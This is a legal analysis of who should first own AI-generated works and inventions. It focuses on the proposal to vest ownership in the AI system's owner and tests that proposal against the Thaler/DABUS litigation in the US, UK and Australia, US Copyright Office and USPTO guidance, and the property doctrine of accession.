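# Giving ownership of AI-generated works to the owner of the AI system: the case from legal certainty and transaction costs

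## The question, the possible owners and the law today

Intellectual property law has not settled who owns AI-generated works. An AI-generated output is a text, image, piece of code, invention or other result that an AI system produces with little or no human creative input to that result. The law could give ownership to the company that built the system, the system's owner, the person who operated it, or nobody. A contribution test looks for the person who contributed enough to the result or made the arrangements necessary for it. A rival proposal, the AI-owner rule, would instead make the owner of the AI system the first owner of its output, unless a contract provides otherwise. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued for this rule in patent law, and Rita Matulionyte and Jyh-An Lee argued for it in copyright in 2022. Supporters expect it to be more certain and cheaper to operate, because finding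 out who owns a machine should be easier than finding out who contributed what.

### Whether a right exists, and who holds it

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy an original work and to make new works from it. A patent is the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, and a government office grants it only after examining an application. The holder of either right can transfer it to someone else (an assignment) or keep it and give someone permission to use the work or invention (a licence). Many people never negotiate over these rights, so the law supplies default rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Under American copyright law, for example, an employer owns what an employee creates on the job unless they both sign an agreement to the contrary.

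Arguments about AI output often confuse subsistence with initial ownership. Subsistence concerns whether a right exists in the output at all. Initial ownership concerns who holds the right when it arises, before any assignment. Under separate provisions of the US Copyright Act, copyright "subsists" in original works of authorship and "vests initially" in the author. Both provisions rely on the notion of an author, which partly explains the confusion.

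A rule giving ownership of AI-generated works to the AI owner has an effect only if copyright exists in those works. If a legislature made the AI owner the first owner of every AI-generated song but the songs had no copyright, the AI owner would gain nothing, because the songs would be in the public domain and anyone could use them. Supporters of the rule therefore have to show either that the law already grants copyright in AI-generated works or that it should.

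### One song and its possible owners

Suppose a music studio pays for access to a model that a developer built and runs on its own servers. The studio hires a consultant to fine-tune the model, training it further on the studio's catalogue so that its output sounds more like those recordings. A composer then enters prompts, discarding the results and trying again until the model produces a usable song.

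The developer designed and trained the system, and the song would not exist without its investment. But its staff had no part in making this song and may never learn that it exists. The user, meaning whoever operates the system to obtain an output, is the composer, or the studio if the composer was working on its behalf. The composer is the person closest to the song but supplied only a series of requests.

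The AI owner is whoever holds the property rights in the system, which is often the developer. Here the owner is harder to identify, because the developer owns the model it built, the studio paid for a customised version of it, and the consultant did the customising. The consultant, who shaped the system but did not build it or work on the song, fits none of the usual labels well.

The suppliers of training data are another group. They are the musicians and labels whose recordings the developer used, and the studio itself, through its catalogue. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress updated on 17 November 2026, gives one count of over 150 lawsuits filed by such copyright owners against AI companies in the United States. These suits generally allege that the companies infringed copyright by copying works for training,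 not that the copyright owners own what the models produce. But if the song is substantially similar to a recording that the developer copied, the recording's owner may be able to sue over the song, whether or not anybody owns it.

The AI system itself cannot own the song, because it is not a legal person and cannot hold property, sign a contract or go to court. The remaining possibility is that nobody owns the song, which is often the case in the United States.

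### Copyright in the United States

The leading American case began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed an AI system he had built, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner, and stated on the form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused to register it. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed that decision on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Abbott argued the appeal for Thaler.

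The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett inferred its meaning from the surrounding provisions. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, which implies that the author can own property. It lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The Act refers to authors' heirs, nationalities and signatures, requires joint authors to intend that their contributions merge into one work, and treats machines as tools. Millett noted that no single provision decides the matter, since copyright protected books by married women in the nineteenth century even though the law barred them from owning the copyrights. But she concluded that, taken together, the provisions make sense only if authors are human. The Copyright Office had formally adopted the human authorship requirement in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act, and the court inferred that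 Congress meant to keep it.

Two of Thaler's fallback arguments bear on the AI-owner rule. The first was that the machine was in effect his employee, so the image was a "work made for hire", which the law treats as authored by the employer. Companies hold copyrights in this way without being human. The D.C. Circuit answered that the employer is only "considered" the author of something a human being created. The district court had said that the provision presupposes "that an interest exists to be claimed". The same subsistence problem, that there is no copyright to own, would defeat any ownership rule.

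Thaler's second argument was that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The judges did not decide this because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office, so it remains open whether building or running an AI system can make someone the author of its output. The court said that the human author of a work made with AI could be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. That description might cover developers and users, but it does not cover someone who merely owns the system.

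When Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the Department of Justice conceded in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) that owning the Creativity Machine might support a claim to physical copies of the images, but denied that it implied any copyright in them. This is one party's argument and no court adopted it, but the text of the Copyright Act supports it by separating ownership of a copyright from ownership of the object that embodies the work.

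On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended it for Thaler. His registration stays refused, and the appeals court's ruling stands as precedent in its own circuit. The denial means very little as a statement of national law. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reports that the Court gave no comment, yet concludes that the justices had "agreed" with the government. That reads too much into the denial, because the Court has said many times that a denial carries "no expression of opinion upon the merits". Rothe (1950), in *Appeal and Error*, discusses Justice Frankfurter's explanation that a denial shows only that fewer than four justices wanted to take the case. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), both sides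 of the wider debate had asked the Court to clarify the status of substantially AI-generated works, and it declined.

Two questions therefore remain. One is whether the Constitution, which empowers Congress to grant rights to "Authors", requires a human author. The appeals court found it unnecessary to decide this. If the Constitution does require one, Congress could not establish the AI-owner rule in copyright law by amending the Copyright Act.

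The other open question is how much a human has to contribute. Thaler had disclaimed any creative part in the image, so his case could not test this. The fullest official answer is in the second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025. The Office concluded that copyright does not protect purely AI-generated material, or material where a human had too little control over the expression. It does protect human expression that remains perceptible in the output, and a person's creative arrangement or modification of AI material. The Office found that prompts alone do not provide enough control, given how current systems work, because a prompt conveys an idea, which copyright never protects, and the system determines how to express it. It compared the user to a client who gives an artist general directions.

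Three earlier decisions, all described by the Congressional Research Service, show what the Office will and will not register. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, it accepted the human-written text and the arrangement of text and pictures but refused the AI-generated illustrations. It refused *SURYAST*, an image for which the applicant had supplied his own photograph and chosen a Van Gogh painting as the style, because the system had determined how to combine the two. It also refused *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an AI image that the applicant had then modified, because he would not disclaim the parts the machine had made. He sued, and in November 2026 the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, was still pending, with both sides asking the judge to rule without a trial on whether prompting can amount to authorship. Courts may give some weight to the Office's view but do not have to follow it, so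 *Allen* could change what can be registered.

Under the Office's approach, the studio has no copyright in a song the composer obtained by prompting alone, however long the prompting took. If the composer wrote the lyrics, or creatively cut up and rearranged the output, copyright covers those contributions. The song is then an AI-assisted work, meaning that a human's own creative choices remain visible in it. If the composer is an employee, the studio counts as the author of the protected parts.

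Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human authorship requirement will have a "thin" practical effect, since it leaves room to protect works that people make with AI. That seems right for AI-assisted works, and the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025. But the effect is considerable for AI-generated output, which the AI-owner rule is meant to cover and in which American law currently recognises no copyright. Adopting the rule in the United States would therefore mean creating a new right as well as choosing its owner.

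### Patents in the United States

Patent law takes a similar position on inventors. In 2022 the federal appeals court for patent cases held that only a natural person can be an inventor, in litigation over DABUS, another of Thaler's systems. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, applies that holding. Its test is conception, which requires the inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, not just a general goal or research plan. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they "generate ideas".

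The guidance replaced a February 2024 notice that had used the *Pannu* factors, a test for joint inventors, to judge whether one person working with an AI system had contributed enough to count as an inventor. The USPTO now applies those factors only to cases with several human contributors, because an AI system cannot be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, point out that the underlying case law has not changed. The administration did change, and examiners now have instructions to read that case law more generously.

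Suppose an engineer at the studio asks an AI system for a quieter microphone and receives a finished design. The engineer had a goal, but unless they also formed the specific solution in their mind, as the test requires, nobody conceived the invention, and without an inventor there is no valid patent. An examiner may never discover this, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. It instructs examiners to reject applications that name an AI system, but a studio that names its engineer could well obtain the patent and learn of the weakness only when a competitor challenges it in court. Initial ownership also works differently than in copyright, because an American patent right belongs first to the human inventor, and an employer normally acquires it by assignment.

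### The European Union

No EU legislation determines who owns AI-generated output. EU copyright law protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice made this test general in *Infopaq* (2009) and tied it to the author's free and creative choices in *Painer* (2011). A song for which nobody made such choices fails the test. This is close to the American result, although national courts decide how much a composer must do to pass and, for the most part, who first owns the work.

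EU law gives the producer of a sound recording a right separate from copyright, which rewards investment and does not require originality. The studio might therefore hold a right in the recording of its song even if the music has no copyright. It is debatable whether that right covers a recording generated entirely by an AI system. A provision of UK copyright law protects computer-generated works with no human author, though the government has proposed to repeal it.

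## The rule that the AI's owner owns the output, and the reasons given for it

Under the AI-owner rule, whoever owns an AI system when it produces an output is the first owner of any copyright or patent in that output, unless a contract provides otherwise. The rule applies regardless of what the owner contributed to the output.

If the law protected the studio's song, the developer would own it under this rule, because the developer owns the model (leaving aside, for now, who owns the customised version). The studio could get ownership only through a contract. If the studio had bought the model outright, it would own the song from the start, whoever wrote the prompts.

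Users may well assume that they own the output. Pearlman (2018), in *Recognizing Artificial Intelligence AI as Authors and Inventors Under U.S. Intellectual Property*, reports that the Associated Press believed it clearly owned the copyright in all the financial and sports stories it used Automated Insights' software to write. If the agency was only a licensee of the software, the AI-owner rule would give that copyright to Automated Insights unless the licence provided otherwise.

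### Where the proposal came from

The ownership question is older than generative AI. Vertinsky and Rice's *Thinking About Thinking Machines* (2002) examined programs that found engineering designs by automated trial and error, and warned that there was "no clear framework for identifying ownership" of the results. It expected particular trouble where several machines and databases had contributed, and advised companies to check who owned and controlled the computers they used. Davies's *An evolutionary step in intellectual property rights* (2011) found British law "woefully inadequate" for computer-generated works and considered creating a new kind of legal person that could hold the rights. Matulionyte and Lee's *Copyright in AI-generated works* (2022) cites Davies both for giving ownership to the AI itself and for giving it to the AI's owner. It also lists Vertinsky and Rice among the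 forerunners of the AI-owner rule, although their comments on paying a machine's owner count against the rule.

Abbott (2016) gave the clearest early statement of the rule in *I Think, Therefore I Invent*. Since a computer cannot hold property, he considered its owner, its developer and its user as possible holders of a patent on its invention. He chose the owner because the law already treats other property this way and because owners would then have more reason to put inventive machines to work.

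Abbott argued against giving ownership to the developer because a developer that had sold a machine would struggle to find out what it later invented. He also argued that buyers would want such machines more if they could keep the inventions, which would reward the developer anyway. He argued against giving ownership to the user because owners who kept the inventions would be more willing to let other people use their machines.

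Abbott combined this rule with a proposal that patents name the AI as the inventor. Otherwise, he reasoned, the law would presumably treat the first person to recognise a computer's invention as its inventor, and that person would usually be the user. American courts have since held that only a human can be an inventor, so his version of the rule would now need a change in US law.

Abbott put the proposal to the USPTO twice. Abbott (2019), in *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, added an exception for AI systems that have no owner, as may be the case with some open-source software. The user could then own the patent, or the invention could enter the public domain. A month later, Abbott (2019), in *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, asked for the same default in copyright, arguing that owning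 the works would make a creative AI more valuable and so encourage people to develop more of them.

IBM, which owns the Watson system, supported the rule for patents, according to Matulionyte and Lee, who cite a 2020 USPTO report on public views. This is some evidence that a large AI owner found the rule workable, but IBM also stood to gain from it.

Abbott had discussed copyright ownership in only a few paragraphs. Matulionyte and Lee argued for the rule at greater length, starting from a remark in a 2020 English judgment on the DABUS patent applications. They left aside authorship, including Abbott's idea of naming the AI as author, and wrote only about initial ownership.

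### The argument in five premises

Matulionyte and Lee conclude from five premises that giving ownership of the output to the AI's owner provides more legal certainty and lower transaction costs than a contribution test would.

1. Nobody has to work out whose input was indispensable. A contribution test may require a court to compare the developer, the user, and the people who trained the system or supplied its data. Under the AI-owner rule, the court asks who owns the system.
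2. No output goes without an owner. If neither the developer nor the user contributed enough, a contribution test may leave the output in the public domain. The AI-owner rule still points to someone.
3. Shared ownership becomes less common. Under a contribution test the developer and the user might both qualify, and each might then need the other's permission to license the work. Most AI systems have a single owner, and people who own one together usually have a working relationship already.
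4. Owners have a reason to give other people access to their systems, because they will own what those people produce.
5. Parties who dislike the result can contract around it cheaply. A user who wants to own the output can offer a higher fee, and competition pushes AI owners towards acceptable terms.

The argument relies on its fifth premise to answer objections to the others. Matulionyte and Lee concede that the rule looks unreasonable when a media company licenses a system to write its articles and then finds that the supplier owns them. They also concede that ordinary users of an online service cannot negotiate its terms. They still defend the rule because they expect contracts and competition to correct most such results.

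All five premises assume that copyright protection for AI-generated works is desirable. Matulionyte and Lee say that they make this assumption and do not enter the debate over whether such copyright should exist, asking only who should hold it. The second premise depends on the assumption directly, since leaving a song in the public domain is a defect only if somebody ought to own it. The premises about cost depend on it too. If nobody owned the song, there would be no owner to identify and no co-owner whose permission anyone needed, so having no right would be cheaper to operate than the AI-owner rule. Cost therefore favours the rule only if there is some other reason to reject leaving the song unowned.

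The first premise does not single out the AI owner either. A rule that the user always owns the output would also spare the courts an inquiry into contributions, provided it applied to every user, however little they contributed. Giving ownership to the system's owner instead needs a further reason, and the one Matulionyte and Lee give is the owner's investment.

### Whether investment can replace creative contribution

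In their view, someone can own an output without having contributed anything substantial to it, because ownership "is about the amount of investment". Someone who has paid for an inventive machine should own its inventions, just as the buyer of an orchard owns the apples without having planted the trees. They support this with cases in which the law already gives rights to people who created nothing.

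An employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write for their jobs, however little it contributed. So the law accepts owners who made no creative contribution, and anyone who objects to the AI-owner rule on that ground alone would have to object to employer ownership too.

But besides investing, an employer hires a particular person, pays wages for the work and can direct what that person does. American law does not give the copyright to everyone who pays for a work. Even if the studio pays a freelance composer the same amount for a commission, the freelancer owns the copyright unless the piece falls into one of a few statutory categories and both sides have signed an agreement that it is made for hire.

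US patent law is stricter still, because an employer needs an assignment to own an employee's invention. Matulionyte and Lee say that the employer is automatically the first owner, which is broadly right for Britain but not for the United States. Pearlman explains that US law implies an assignment where the employer hired the person specifically to invent. He cites *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* (1933), in which the Supreme Court explained that such an employee "has only produced that which he was employed to invent". In that case two government scientists kept their patents, although they had worked in a government laboratory, because nobody had hired them to make those inventions. The government got only a right to use the inventions.

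In *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Ownership* (2018), Schuster applies similar case law to AI and argues that financing, owning or operating an AI system does not make anyone the inventor of what it produces. In *TS Holdings v. Schwab* (2011), a company had hired Barry Schwab to create a video product for marketing cars. It later claimed to be a joint inventor because it had financed and initiated the work, and a federal court in Michigan rejected the claim. The case does not refute Matulionyte and Lee, who write about ownership rather than inventorship, and a company in that position can still acquire a patent by assignment. But it does show that in American patent law, financing an invention is not enough to make someone its first owner.

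Matulionyte and Lee also mention assignment, where a buyer acquires a right without having created anything. Assignment is weaker support for the AI-owner rule, because the buyer gets the right from somebody who already held it, while the rule is meant to determine who holds it first.

Their best comparison is with the producers of records and films. Most countries, including those in the EU, make the record company the first owner of the separate right in a recording, while the songwriter keeps the copyright in the music. Lawyers sometimes call such recordings entrepreneurial works, because the right exists to encourage investment in bringing works to the public. Several scholars place computer-generated works in this group, since they involve no human creativity. Matulionyte and Lee conclude that whoever invested in producing the work should own it.

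The record company, though, paid for a particular recording by booking the musicians and the recording time. An AI owner has invested in a system that can make any number of songs, and may not know that a particular one exists. The studio put money into its own song, as distinct from the model. British law defines the producer of a recording as the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary" for making it. This is a test of contribution, and British law uses the same phrase for computer-generated works, which Matulionyte and Lee criticise as uncertain. If the analogy holds, it favours the studio at least as much as the developer.

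The argument from investment also fits poorly with American copyright. In *Feist* (1991) the Supreme Court held that the labour of compiling a telephone directory, the "sweat of the brow", did not earn copyright in its listings, because copyright requires originality. Pearlman uses the decision to argue for protecting AI output: if effort does not earn copyright, ease of production should not be a reason to deny it. But the decision also means that the cost of building a model cannot supply the originality that its output lacks. *Feist* concerns whether copyright exists, so it would not stop a legislature from choosing an investor as the owner of a right that already existed. Together with the example of the record companies, it suggests that an investment argument supports a separate, narrower right in AI output better than it supports copyright.

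### Treating the AI as an employee

Other writers reached a similar result through the American doctrine of work made for hire. Thaler's claim under it failed because no human had created his image. Annemarie Bridy, a law professor, argued in 2012 that the doctrine could accommodate AI authorship without much difficulty. As Abbott quotes her, it is already "a mechanism for vesting copyright directly in a legal person" who did not create the work. The law could then acknowledge that a machine had produced a picture while giving the copyright to a person or company. Abbott used the doctrine only as a precedent for authors that are not human.

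Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, another law professor, made a fuller proposal in 2017. She suggested treating the AI system as a creative employee or independent contractor of its user, so that the people or companies using the system would own what it produces and be responsible for it.

Her version shows why the comparison is a weak argument for the AI-owner rule. Applying it requires identifying the employer, and in ordinary employment that depends largely on who has the right to direct the work. When a composer prompts a model on the developer's servers, the composer decides what to ask for and when to stop. The developer controls how the system works in general, so it also has a claim to be the employer, and the doctrine does not determine which of them is. A court would have to examine each party's role, which is the inquiry the AI-owner rule was supposed to avoid.

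Payment also runs the other way. An employer pays the worker and receives the work in return, whereas an AI owner receives a subscription fee from the user and, under the AI-owner rule, the song as well. A legislature could still declare the AI owner to be the employer, but the rule would then rest mainly on that declaration, with little support from the analogy.

### The buyer who does nothing more

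The investment argument is hardest to defend when someone buys an inventive AI and contributes nothing else. Abbott raised this problem himself, using the film *Her*, in which a writer buys an AI that arranges his existing writings into a book and sends it to a publisher. He thought it unappealing for the buyer to own the AI's contribution after only buying the machine and either asking it for something or licensing it to someone else.

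Abbott answered that the developer can protect itself by charging a price that reflects the inventions the machine is likely to make, or by remaining the owner and licensing the machine instead of selling it. Matulionyte and Lee go further and see no unfairness to correct. They imagine Thaler selling DABUS to a company that uses it to make inventions without contributing to them, and they find it reasonable for the company to own the patents because it has invested in the machine.

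The buyer's right to the output rewards the developer, who did the work, by raising the price the developer can charge for the machine. This makes it less of a problem than it seems that the buyer did nothing except pay. Suppose a company would pay $1 million for an inventive machine if its competitors could freely copy the inventions, and $1.5 million if it would own the patents. The developer can then charge up to $500,000 more if the buyer gets the patents.

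However, the same reasoning applies if the patents go to users. A laboratory renting the machine would also pay more if it could keep the inventions, and the owner could raise the rent accordingly. The machine is worth more because the inventions are patentable, whichever party holds the patents. So the argument that rights in the output encourage people to build AI systems supports having such rights, but it does little to show that the AI owner should hold them.

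"The amount of investment" is also a weak justification for the rule, because the owner of the system is often the largest investor, but not always. A company that bought DABUS cheaply from a bankrupt seller would own its inventions just as fully as one that had paid the full price, while a laboratory that spent far more on posing the problem and testing the results would own nothing by default. If investment is the reason for the rule, then ownership of the system is a rough substitute for measuring investment, though someone might still defend the rule because measuring investment directly would be expensive.

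Another objection is that sales and licence fees may already have repaid the investment. The Beijing Internet Court took this view in *Feilin v. Baidu* (2019), a dispute over an article that drew on a report generated by a legal database. It said that the database's developer had already recovered its costs through licence fees or its rights in the software, and that if anyone should have rights in the report, it was the user, who had plans for it. Matulionyte and Lee treat these remarks as the judge's policy opinion, because they were not based on the copyright statute and were not the main ground of the decision. They also reply that the user had typed in a single search term and invested very little in the software. This is a fair reply to the user's claim, but it does not address repayment.

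Vertinsky and Rice raised this difficulty in 2002. They suggested that people might come to rent the "inventor" instead of licensing the invention, paying the machine's owner to use it on their own problems. Because the rent would reward the owner even without a patent, they thought this would reduce the net benefit to society of granting patents.

A defender of the AI-owner rule can reply that the owner is not paid twice, because fees depend on who owns the output by default. Abbott expected users to pay extra if they wanted the patents and to receive a discount if they left them with the owner, who would then be giving up some of the fee in exchange for the output. This is plausible where two companies negotiate a licence, but much less so where a service offers everyone the same subscription. Neither Abbott nor Matulionyte and Lee offer evidence that such discounts exist.

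American experience weakens the claim that developers need to own the output as well. Companies have built generative AI systems and sold access to them in the United States, where the law recognises no copyright in purely AI-generated works. They might have invested more if they could have owned the output, but they did not need to own it to invest.

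## Whether owning a machine means owning what it produces

Supporters of the AI-owner rule also appeal to accession, a doctrine of ordinary property law under which the owner of a thing owns what it produces. The owner of an apple tree owns the apples, and the owner of a cow owns its calf.

Accession settles ownership regardless of who contributed what, so the farmer owns the calf even if a neighbour fed the cow all winter. Accession also requires no transfer, because the calf belongs to the farmer from birth and never to the cow. This makes the doctrine attractive for AI, since a machine cannot own its output or assign it to anyone. If accession covered the studio's song, the developer would own it as the farmer owns the calf.

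Matulionyte and Lee say that the AI-owner rule reflects general principles of property law, and they quote Abbott's view that it is "most consistent with the rules governing ownership of property". The courts have examined that claim closely because Stephen Thaler relied on it when he tried to patent the output of his AI system DABUS in the United Kingdom. Abbott was one of his lawyers throughout that dispute.

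### Thaler's applications

Thaler applied for two UK patents in October and November 2018, one for a food container and one for a light beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), which ended the dispute over these applications, Thaler stated that he was not the inventor. Companies often apply for patents on their employees' inventions, but an applicant who is not the inventor must say who is and how the right to the patent passed to the applicant. In July 2019 Thaler answered that DABUS was the inventor and that he had the right because he owned DABUS.

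Under the Patents Act 1977, only three groups can be granted a patent: inventors, people who already had the right to the invention when the inventor made it, and people who later take over the right from either group. People in the second group must have gained the right through a rule of law or an earlier agreement with the inventor. Thaler said he was not the inventor, and he could not have made an agreement with a machine. He therefore needed a rule of law that gave him each invention when DABUS produced it, and he argued that accession was that rule.

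A hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office rejected the applications in December 2019. He decided that DABUS could not be an inventor because it was not a person, that it had nothing to transfer, and that owning it did not entitle Thaler to a patent. The office and every court that heard his appeals accepted, for the purposes of the case, Thaler's account that DABUS had made the inventions by itself, and nobody investigated whether it was true.

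### What the High Court decided in 2020

Mr Justice Marcus Smith dismissed Thaler's appeal on 21 September 2020. He agreed that an inventor must be a person, and he called the claim based on ownership hopeless. He reasoned that DABUS was a thing, so it could not hold property or transfer it (Lambert 2020, *Thaler v The Comptroller*).

Thaler's lawyers had argued that "if you own the machine, you own the output of that ...". They pointed to the provision of UK copyright law on computer-generated works, which treats the person who undertook the necessary arrangements as the author. The judge did not accept the parallel, because copyright arises automatically while somebody has to apply for a patent. The parallel would have given the AI-owner rule only weak support in any case, since authorship under the provision depends on making the arrangements, which Thaler had done as well as owning the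 machine.

The judge accepted that the owner of a tree generally owns its fruit. But according to HSF Kramer's *Human says no* (2020), he added that patent law has no equivalent rule, so Thaler could not get a patent simply because he owned DABUS and DABUS had invented something. He also refused permission to appeal, writing in his order, the High Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2020), that he saw "no real prospects of the appeal succeeding".

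The judge concluded that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to whatever it produced, but Matulionyte and Lee misread him as holding that it did, and they built their proposal on that reading. Their main evidence is his sentence about the fruit tree, which comes from the paragraph explaining why Thaler's claim must fail. They also quote a footnote in which the judge considers what would follow if ownership were enough to transfer an invention "contrary to my conclusion", and says that someone would then have to specify which forms of ownership or control were sufficient. Matulionyte and Lee discuss at length whether an owner must also control the system, but they do not address the phrase "contrary to my conclusion", which rejects the idea that ownership is enough.

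The judge did leave a different argument open, which may explain Matulionyte and Lee's reading. Thaler had refused to call himself the inventor because he thought he would be taking credit for an invention that was not his. The judge said that he "in no way" regarded it as improper to argue that the owner or controller of an AI system is the "actual deviser of the invention", the Act's definition of an inventor. Lambert reports that the judge thought this argument would have fitted Thaler's general principle much better. The judge expressed no view on whether it would succeed. In their abstract, Matulionyte and Lee say only that an AI owner "can possibly claim" the patent, which is closer to what the judge said.

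Even if that argument succeeded, it would not establish the AI-owner rule. The owner would receive the patent as its inventor, so a court would first have to decide whether owning or controlling a machine counts as devising what the machine produces. The AI-owner rule is meant to avoid such questions about contribution.

### The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court

The Court of Appeal decided *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents Trade Marks and Designs* (2021) a year later. Nobody disputed that Thaler had built DABUS and set it up to produce the inventions. All three judges agreed that an inventor must be a person. The Comptroller-General, who heads the patent office, also challenged the High Court's remark about fruit. His counsel argued that the rule, though undoubted for physical objects, did not extend to intangible rights such as intellectual property.

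Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing agreed with him. According to CMS's *Court of Appeal divided on patent office treatment of AI applications*, Thaler's counsel could not cite any case that applied accession to something intangible produced by a physical thing. He also conceded that the doctrine does not apply when one person takes a digital photograph with another person's camera, so the camera's owner does not own the photograph.

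A supporter of the AI-owner rule can fairly answer that the photographer is an author, whereas nobody was the author of what DABUS produced. The camera example shows that owning the equipment does not override a human creator's claim, but it leaves open who should own the output when there is no human creator. Thaler's only remaining argument on that question depended on legal authority, and he had none.

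Lord Justice Birss dissented, but he did not endorse the fruit analogy as a basis for ownership. He thought the office should let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was and how he claimed the right. In his view, the office did not have to be satisfied that the claim was good.

Matulionyte and Lee's article appeared in February 2022, after the Court of Appeal's decision. They note that the court upheld the High Court but did not specifically address whether Thaler could be listed as both inventor and owner. The majority had, however, decided a question that matters more for Matulionyte and Lee's proposal, which is whether the owner of a machine also owns the intangible things it produces.

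The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 20 December 2023. Lord Kitchin's judgment deals with ownership in paragraphs 74 to 90. Thaler argued that the inventions were the fruits of DABUS, and no surprise because he had designed it to invent. He also argued that he was the first person to possess them. Lord Kitchin found two fundamental problems with this.

One problem was that the argument assumed DABUS could be an inventor. Under the Patents Act every claim to a patent starts with a human inventor, so a rule of law can pass the right to somebody else only if there was an inventor who would otherwise have had it. Thaler himself said there was no human inventor, so his claim would have failed even if accession did apply to inventions.

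Thaler had also wrongly treated an invention as if it were a physical object. Lord Kitchin said that accession concerns new tangible property produced by existing tangible property, such as a calf born to a cow. DABUS had produced concepts for devices and descriptions of how to make them. The Act refers to property in an invention, but he explained that it confers a right to apply for a patent and to receive one if the invention qualifies. He saw "no principled basis" for extending accession to that right, and he rejected the argument about first possession without discussing it separately.

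The missing inventor is a problem only for patents, because UK copyright law can protect a computer-generated work that has no human author. The doctrine's limit to physical objects would also affect someone claiming copyright in a song, since a song is as intangible as an invention. However, Lord Kitchin gave little explanation for that limit.

He also repeated the High Court's hint that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. A user of an AI system could fit this description without owning it. Thaler then tried something similar with new applications derived from the original ones. They named him as the inventor because, according to his Artificial Inventor Project, he had caused DABUS to make the inventions. The High Court dismissed his appeal in September 2025. According to IPKat's *No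 take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), it held that he could not claim inventions that he had previously attributed to DABUS. Someone who claimed from the outset to be the inventor could presumably still make the argument.

### The Australian judgment that went the other way

In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, decided on 30 July 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted something close to the AI-owner rule, though his decision stood for a few months. He held that DABUS could be an inventor under Australian law, so he had to consider how Thaler could have obtained the right to its inventions.

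The Australian statute allows a patent to be granted to a person who derives title to the invention from the inventor. King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Court of Australia finds an artificial intelligence system can be an inventor* quotes Justice Beach's view that title can be derived not only by assignment but also by "other means by which an interest may be conferred". He reasoned that Thaler owned and controlled DABUS and would therefore own its inventions when they came into his possession. DABUS did not need to have owned them first. Similarly, under the doctrine of accession, a farmer owns a calf because he owns the cow that bore it.

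The judgment would have been a limited precedent even if it had been upheld on appeal. Thaler held the copyright in the source code, owned and operated the computer, and received the results, so Justice Beach did not have to choose between an owner and a user. The developer and the studio are separate companies, and his reasoning does not determine which of them would have the stronger claim.

On 13 April 2022, in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*, five judges of the Federal Court of Australia allowed the Commissioner's appeal and set aside the primary judge's orders. They held that an inventor must be a natural person, so Thaler had no inventor from whom to derive title. No judgment now in force in either country gives a patent to someone because they own the machine.

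### Why an invention is not like an apple

The courts' distinction between physical things and information is better justified by the purpose of ownership than by tangibility alone, since some intangible property also produces income for its owner. Dividends, for example, go to whoever owns the shares.

Only one person can eat an apple. If the law named no owner, the grower and a passer-by might fight over it, and the grower would have less reason to look after the tree. Someone has to have the apple, and giving it to the tree's owner is a simple way to decide. Dividends are similar, because a company cannot pay the same money to two people.

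A text or an invention can be copied without loss. If a thousand people copy the studio's song, the studio still has it. The law therefore doesn't need to choose one person who may have the song. It needs to decide whether anyone may stop others from copying it, and accession has never been a rule for deciding that.

Suppose DABUS had controlled a moulding machine and made one of its food containers from Thaler's plastic. Accession, or a very similar principle, would explain why Thaler owned that container. A patent would go much further, letting him stop a factory elsewhere from making the same container with its own plastic and machines. Since the factory would have taken nothing he already had, his ownership of the first container cannot explain why the factory should have to stop.

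Owning an apple tree does not entitle its owner to stop a neighbour from growing the same kind of apple. Many countries do grant an exclusive right over new plant varieties, but under special legislation and generally to the breeder. A person who buys one of the trees owns its fruit but gets no right over the variety. Taken strictly, the analogy therefore gives the buyer of an AI system the physical copies that the system makes and leaves the intellectual property to be decided separately. The US government took much the same position on the images from Thaler's Creativity Machine.

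Thaler's argument from first possession has the same weakness. Cole Schotz's *A Common Law Theory of Ownership for AI-Created Properties* describes an article in which Arjun Padmanabhan and Tanner Wadsworth combine accession with the law of capture, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever first catches it. The first person to hold a piece of information can keep it from others while it stays secret. Once it is public, everyone can hold it at once, and the first holder needs some other right to exclude them.

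Capture also need not give the output to the AI owner. When the composer prompts the developer's model, the file exists first on the developer's servers, but the composer is probably the first person to hear the song. Accession supports the developer's claim, while capture could support either claim. Thaler did not face this difficulty because he owned DABUS and also received its output.

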